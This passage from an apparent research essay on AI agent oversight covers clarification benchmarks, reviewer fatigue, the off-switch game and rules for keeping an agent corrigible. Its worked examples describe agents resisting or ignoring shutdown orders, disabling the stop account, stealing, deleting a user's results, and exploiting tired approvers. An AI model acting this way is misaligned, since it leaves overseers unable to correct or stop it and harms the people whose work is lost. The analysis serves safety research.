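Agents that carry out tasks, rather than answer questions, tend to ask for clarification too rarely and about the wrong things. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured necessary information in 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask.

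The drop makes agents look worse at finding gaps than they are, because each task had three to five gaps and an agent had to fill all of them to succeed. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, the most of any model. In the software tasks, no model found even 40%.

More recent agents still ask rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that used a web browser for simulated people, who made requests in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and none of the other seven in more than 5%. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question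 didn't make up for the less precise requests, so a rule that makes agents ask more often may not improve their results.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in real use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). Many of the stops were about what the user wanted. However, Claude itself sorted the stops into categories, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

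### How carefully people review

A well-chosen request for approval does little good if the person grants it without reading it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

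Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify asking users for fewer approvals. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But other evidence is consistent with that result. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of code written by humans did not rise over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality.

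Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

Deferring more often can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one of an agent's hundred actions is dangerous, and reviewers are as attentive as Anthropic's testers. If the agent asks about all hundred, and reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first fifty requests and 5% in the rest, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is 11%. If it asks about only ten, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, the chance of stopping it is about 15%. Both chances are low, but asking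 about ten actions takes a tenth of the reviewers' time.

Clearer displays may not make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks and watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex.

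People seem to pay more attention when they are asked what they want. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may simply contain more to object to, but the difference is large enough to favour asking people to review whole plans.

### When deferring improves the decision

Deferring improves a decision when the default does little harm in the meantime and the person who receives the decision either knows something the agent doesn't or has the authority to settle a conflict the agent shouldn't settle. Schedule Z meets these conditions if the head hears about it in the afternoon. The head can weigh A's loss against B's gain, perhaps find A another machine, and explain the result to both. The queue does no damage before the evening.

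Now suppose the agent finds that it could delete A's results to make room for B's and C's. The unanimity rule forbids the deletion, so the agent defers, and its request for approval reaches the head after fifty routine ones. If the head is as tired by then as Anthropic's testers were, the head will approve the deletion 95% of the time, and A would have been safer if the agent had dropped the idea. The agent should therefore never turn an action the rule forbids into a request that someone can approve with one click. It should tell the head who would lose and by how much, set out the alternatives, and keep A's results if nobody replies.

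## Whether the rule keeps an AI open to correction

The laboratory's agent takes its questions to the head, but the head may also need to interrupt it when it hasn't asked anything. An AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist being corrected or shut down by the people entitled to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the conditions that the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

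The unanimity rule seems to keep an AI open to correction. If obeying an order to stop is the default, the AI may resist only when every admissible weighting ranks resisting above obeying, so a single weighting that favours stopping is enough to rule out resistance.

Suppose the agent is halfway through moving the laboratory's files when the head tells it to stop, and two evaluations are admissible. Under the first, the head has probably noticed a fault, and carrying on is worth 1 point less than stopping. Under the second, the head is probably mistaken, and carrying on is worth 20 points more than stopping.

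| Rule | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | carrying on loses 1 under the first evaluation | stops |
| Maxmin on gains | the lowest gain from carrying on is −1 | stops |
| Average of the two evaluations | carrying on is worth 9.5 | carries on |
| Minimax regret | stopping may fall short by 20, carrying on by only 1 | carries on |
| Maximality | neither option beats the other | may do either |

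Under the unanimity rule, the agent would still stop if the second figure were 20,000. An averaging agent resists being stopped whenever it expects enough benefit from continuing, and a faulty agent may expect a large benefit.

### How the protection can fail

The agent obeys an order to stop only if at least one evaluation favours stopping when the order arrives, and learning can remove every evaluation that does. Suppose carrying on gains 10 if there is no fault and loses 30 if there is. If the probability of a fault is p, carrying on is worth 10 − 40p, which is positive when p is below 0.25. The agent's belief set at first contains values of p from 0.05 to 0.6. At 0.6 carrying on is worth −14, so the agent would stop. It then checks its records and narrows the range to 0.01–0.2. Carrying on is now worth at least 2, so the agent ignores the order.

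If the records are accurate, the agent has made a good decision. But people most need an off switch when an agent is confident and wrong, and in that case all of its evaluations may share the same mistake. An agent that plans far ahead can also come to act on a single weighting, which removes the disagreement among its evaluations even though it has learned nothing.

The protection also disappears if stopping isn't the default. If the default is to finish the current operation, stopping needs unanimous support. In the example with two evaluations, stopping is worth 1 under the first and −20 under the second, so the same disagreement that protected the head's order now makes the agent carry on.

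An agent can even disable its off switch before anyone tries to use it. Suppose the move to the new storage system deletes some old accounts, including the one the head uses to stop the agent. Apart from that, the move is worth 5 under every evaluation. Losing the account would reduce that value by 30 if the head needed it, and the agent puts the chance of that at 0.1 at most. The plan's worst expected value is 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 2, so the rule permits it. If the head later tries to stop the agent, the order won't reach it, so the agent will keep running even if it would have obeyed.

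Thornley considers a similar case in his work on shutdown, where an agent might build a factory on top of its own off switch simply because the site is convenient. He proposes giving people several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

### The off-switch game

The unanimity rule can stop an agent from resisting human supervision, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to want it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a situation in which an agent would have such a reason. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know U.

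The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action only if it does no harm. Waiting then gives the robot all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Theorem 1 in the paper says that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

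Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10. The table shows how the value of each choice depends on the robot's confidence that the action is worth 10.

| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if the human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

When the human errs 20% of the time, the robot should wait if its confidence is between 20% and 80%, act if it is above 80%, and switch itself off if it is below 20%. It therefore waits only when the human is more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the robot still has less reason to wait the more certain it is and the more mistakes the human makes.

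They accept that a robot should sometimes bypass a human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent might wrongly bypass the head of the laboratory too.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Garber and colleagues developed a more troubling extension, in which the players have private information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this extension shows that even a robot that shares the human's goals may then resist shutdown.

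The robot in this game waits because it can learn from the human's answer, not because its evaluations conflict, since it has only one probability distribution. As it learns what the human wants, it has less to learn from the answer, and its incentive to wait shrinks towards zero. Learning therefore weakens this protection as well as the one the unanimity rule provides.

### Forcing people to rank what they can't compare

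Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the game so that the robot learns from the human's choices. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options. The robot uses them to estimate the human's utilities and how uncertain each estimate is. It then finds a new option to replace the status quo and chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer.

The human in this model may be "boundedly rational", which means that they sometimes pick the worse of two options. They pick the better one with probability

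Φ(d / (√2 σ)),

where d is the difference in utility, σ is the size of the person's errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1, the person chooses wrongly 24% of the time when the difference is 1, but only about 2% of the time when it is 3.

Proposition 1 covers four cases.

| | Robot certain of the human's utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | deferring is as good as the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
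| Human sometimes errs | deferring is never optimal | deferring is optimal only if its expected value is at least as high as that of the other two moves |

The robot has a reason to defer to a human who sometimes errs only if it is uncertain. If sending a message carries any penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages.

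They also ran 1,000 simulations, each time drawing a random utility function and giving the robot 30 comparisons that contained errors. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. The other robots used three different methods to represent their uncertainty and made similar decisions. Proposition 1 already implies the first result, so the simulations are more useful as evidence that a rough model of uncertainty is good enough. But each simulated human had only one utility function, so the simulations didn't test what happens when someone can't compare two options.

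That case matters because developers usually make people choose. Suppose researcher A is again torn over moving to faster but less reliable machines, and the move gains 3 on speed and loses 2 on reliability. If the agent insists on an answer, A settles on a weight for speed that varies from day to day, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a weight of w, the move is worth 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2, so A chooses it whenever w is above 0.4, which happens on about 84% of days. On the other days, A chooses to keep the old machines.

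A therefore looks boundedly rational to the agent, as Benavoli and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4. Suppose the agent ignores its own uncertainty and uses the average weight, at which the move is worth 0.5. It expects A to approve the move 84% of the time, so deferring is worth only about 0.42. The agent mistakes A's conflict for carelessness and moves the jobs without asking.

If A may answer that the options are incomparable, the agent can learn two utilities instead of one. It then compares moves on speed and reliability separately. Acting gives 3 for speed and −2 for reliability. Deferring gives 0 for both, because A keeps the old machines unless the new ones are better in both respects. Acting is better for speed but worse for reliability, so it doesn't dominate deferring. More generally, by Proposition 5, no other move dominates deferring if the human is rational, whether or not the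 agent is uncertain.

This gives the agent a reason to defer that doesn't depend on ignorance about A. A will still be torn between speed and reliability no matter how many more questions the agent asks. In the original off-switch game, by contrast, a robot that knew everything about A would gain nothing by waiting.

But Proposition 5 allows the robot to defer without requiring it to. Neither deferring nor acting beats the other, so an agent that follows maximality may still bypass A. The unanimity rule prevents this by requiring the agent to defer whenever the evaluations conflict.

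The proposition also needs a restriction. Suppose a change will either gain 10 on speed and lose 1 on reliability, or gain 10 on reliability and lose 1 on speed. A knows which, but the agent thinks they are equally likely. A would be torn in both cases and keep the status quo, so deferring gains 0 on both speed and reliability. Acting has an expected gain of 4.5 on both, so it dominates deferring even though A is rational. Benavoli and colleagues do say their results hold specifically where one option is strictly better than the other, which isn't true here.

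The unanimity rule fails to protect A's decision in this example too, though the change it permits may be a good gamble. At even odds, the change is worth 4.5 under every weighting of speed and reliability, so the agent makes it without asking A, who would certainly have refused. The agent would do the same if its belief set allowed any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, because the change would still be worth at least 0.1.

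The model also has only one human, who has no reason to lie because the robot's only goal is to serve them. In a group, C can gain by overstating a loss. Benavoli and colleagues leave games with several humans to future work.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's proposal for making agents accept shutdown uses incomplete preferences about shutdown itself, rather than conflicts among the agent's stakeholders. It responds to his theorem about agents that can influence their own off switch. As Thorstad explains it, an agent that prefers the outcome if nobody presses the switch will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to make them press it. Thornley also argues that an agent able to make the distinctions it needs to be useful will often have one preference or the other.

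Thornley wants to train agents to have no preference between "trajectories" of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent can still prefer finishing more jobs to finishing fewer when the trajectories are the same length, but no improvement is large enough to make it prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. Making the agent exactly indifferent wouldn't solve the problem, because a slight improvement on either side would break the tie. An agent trained Thornley's way can avoid money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it.

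Suppose shutdown will come either tonight or tomorrow night, and resisting takes the effort needed to finish one job.

| Choice | Jobs finished if shutdown comes tonight | Jobs finished if it comes tomorrow | Chance that it comes tonight | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 30 | 90% | 12 |
| Resist | 9 | 29 | 10% | 27 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of jobs resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares complying with resisting separately for each shutdown date, as though it couldn't change the date. Complying finishes one more job than resisting with either date, so the agent complies.

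This is a kind of unanimity rule in which the possible lengths replace the weightings. As a safeguard, it has two advantages over the laboratory's rule. First, the agent's disregard for the shutdown date doesn't depend on missing information, so learning more won't make it start to care. Second, the preference it lacks is about shutdown itself. Under the laboratory's rule, A, B and C might disagree about the queue but all want the agent to keep running.

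Training such an agent requires an unusual reward. In experiments by Cullen, Thornley and others, which Thorstad describes, agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The reward was designed to make them choose the game's length at random. They learned to choose each length almost equally often, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

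### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad objects that this training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two. An agent trained to choose each length half the time collects 1.5 on average. If the long game offered 101 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 101 and the second agent an average of 51. The experimenters would still give the second agent the highest possible score for usefulness, because they compare it only with the best result for each length. Thorstad notes that they acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

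Thornley had already addressed a similar worry. He argues that in real use every choice leaves some chance of each shutdown date, as in the table above, so the agent won't choose at random between complying and resisting, and it can still make long-term investments. But it will be reckless. It might steal $2 instead of earning $1, even if the theft would probably get it shut down before it could earn $100 later. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. That is reasonable for small thefts, but it wouldn't help A if the agent had already deleted A's results.

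Thorstad also questions how much the theorem shows about agents that someone has asked to stop. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but prefers to drop them if he tells it to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to obey.

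A request to stop can make the unanimity rule work again by giving the agent evidence of a fault. In the earlier example, the agent had checked its records and put the probability of a fault between 0.01 and 0.2. Suppose the head orders a stop in 90% of cases where there is a fault and 10% where there isn't. The order then raises the agent's range to about 0.08 to 0.69. The worst-case value of carrying on is now about −18, so the agent stops. But if the records had given a range of 0.001 to 0.03, the order would raise the upper limit only to about 0.22. Carrying on would still be worth at least 1.3, so the agent would carry on despite the order.

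Thorstad mainly asks whether the difficulty of shutting down AI systems supports fears of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. He argues that anyone who uses Thornley's theorem to support those fears must show that agents would care so little about human preferences that they would defy even an urgent warning. His argument is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction. It is less reassuring for a designer, who needs the off switch to work even if the agent misjudges the evidence or doesn't respect people's wishes. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent shutdown requests to seven language models in the middle of tasks. None complied fully in every scenario, although overall non-compliance was only 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the type of task.

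### Putting shutdown first

A designer could try to guarantee that at least one evaluation always favours stopping. If that evaluation assigned value only to obedience, ordinary actions would have zero value under it. The unanimity rule requires a positive value under every evaluation, so the agent could never act. The evaluation would therefore have to assign value to the agent's tasks as well, and enough value to obedience to outweigh those tasks whenever the two conflict.

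Benavoli and colleagues show why no fixed bonus for obeying an order to stop is always large enough. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and obeying the order is worth 50. An agent with six tasks left could gain 60 by ignoring the order. A bonus of 1,000 would fail once more than a hundred tasks were left. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the agent could no longer tell a useful plan from a useless one.

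The proposed solution gives each plan two scores and compares the second only when the first scores are equal. The first score is 1 if the agent follows the shutdown instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the value of the tasks it completes. Stopping with no tasks finished scores (1, 0), so it ranks above resisting shutdown and completing tasks worth 1,000, which scores (0, 1,000). Proposition 7 proves that this ordering can represent the preferences that the bonus was meant to produce. Decision theorists call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lower good can make up for a loss of the higher one.

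The first score has to depend on what the human has asked for, because a robot that always valued being off would try to cause its own shutdown, and one that always valued being on would try to prevent it. A robot could easily learn one of these attitudes from people's choices. If the data don't record whether anyone had ordered a shutdown, it will learn whichever choice was more common. Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build in the priority and use the data only to learn the value of tasks, but they leave open how to do this in practice. *The Oversight Game* cites a related framework by Nayebi that also ranks goals in a strict order and provably meets criteria for corrigibility without relying on uncertainty about what people want.

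Strict priorities work badly when the agent isn't sure it can satisfy them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of death. They think shutdown is easier to handle, since the instruction is relatively clear and people can prepare for the result, for example by having a pilot ready when an aircraft's autopilot switches off.

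That is convincing for an order the agent has already received, but less so for orders that may come later. If the agent put the chance of obeying future orders above everything else, it would abandon a whole night's jobs to raise that chance from 99.9998% to 99.9999%. If it gave priority only to orders it had already received, it could delete the head's account before the head gave any.

### What the unanimity rule can add

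The unanimity rule supports corrigibility but doesn't produce it. The laboratory first needs a fixed instruction that the agent must stop when the head tells it to, regardless of the evaluations. When there is no such order, the rule can govern what the agent does by making it refer disputed actions to the head, who may notice a problem in time to correct it.

The rule can also help protect the off switch between orders. The laboratory could list the working ways to stop the agent and add a test that rejects any plan that reduces their number. The test should allow plans that leave the number unchanged, as most good plans do. The move to the new storage system would then fail because it deletes the head's account, and the agent could propose a version that keeps the account. This protects only the ways of stopping the agent that are on the list.

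Corrections to the agent's values also need an exemption from the rule. Suppose Z is the only alternative to the existing queue, and the head lowers the maximum weight anyone can have to 0.4, at which Z passes. If the agent judged this correction by its old weightings, it would reject the correction and keep the queue, because Z fails when A has the higher weight that the correction rules out. The agent has to accept the new maximum because the head has the authority to set it, even if some of the agent's present evaluations count against the change.
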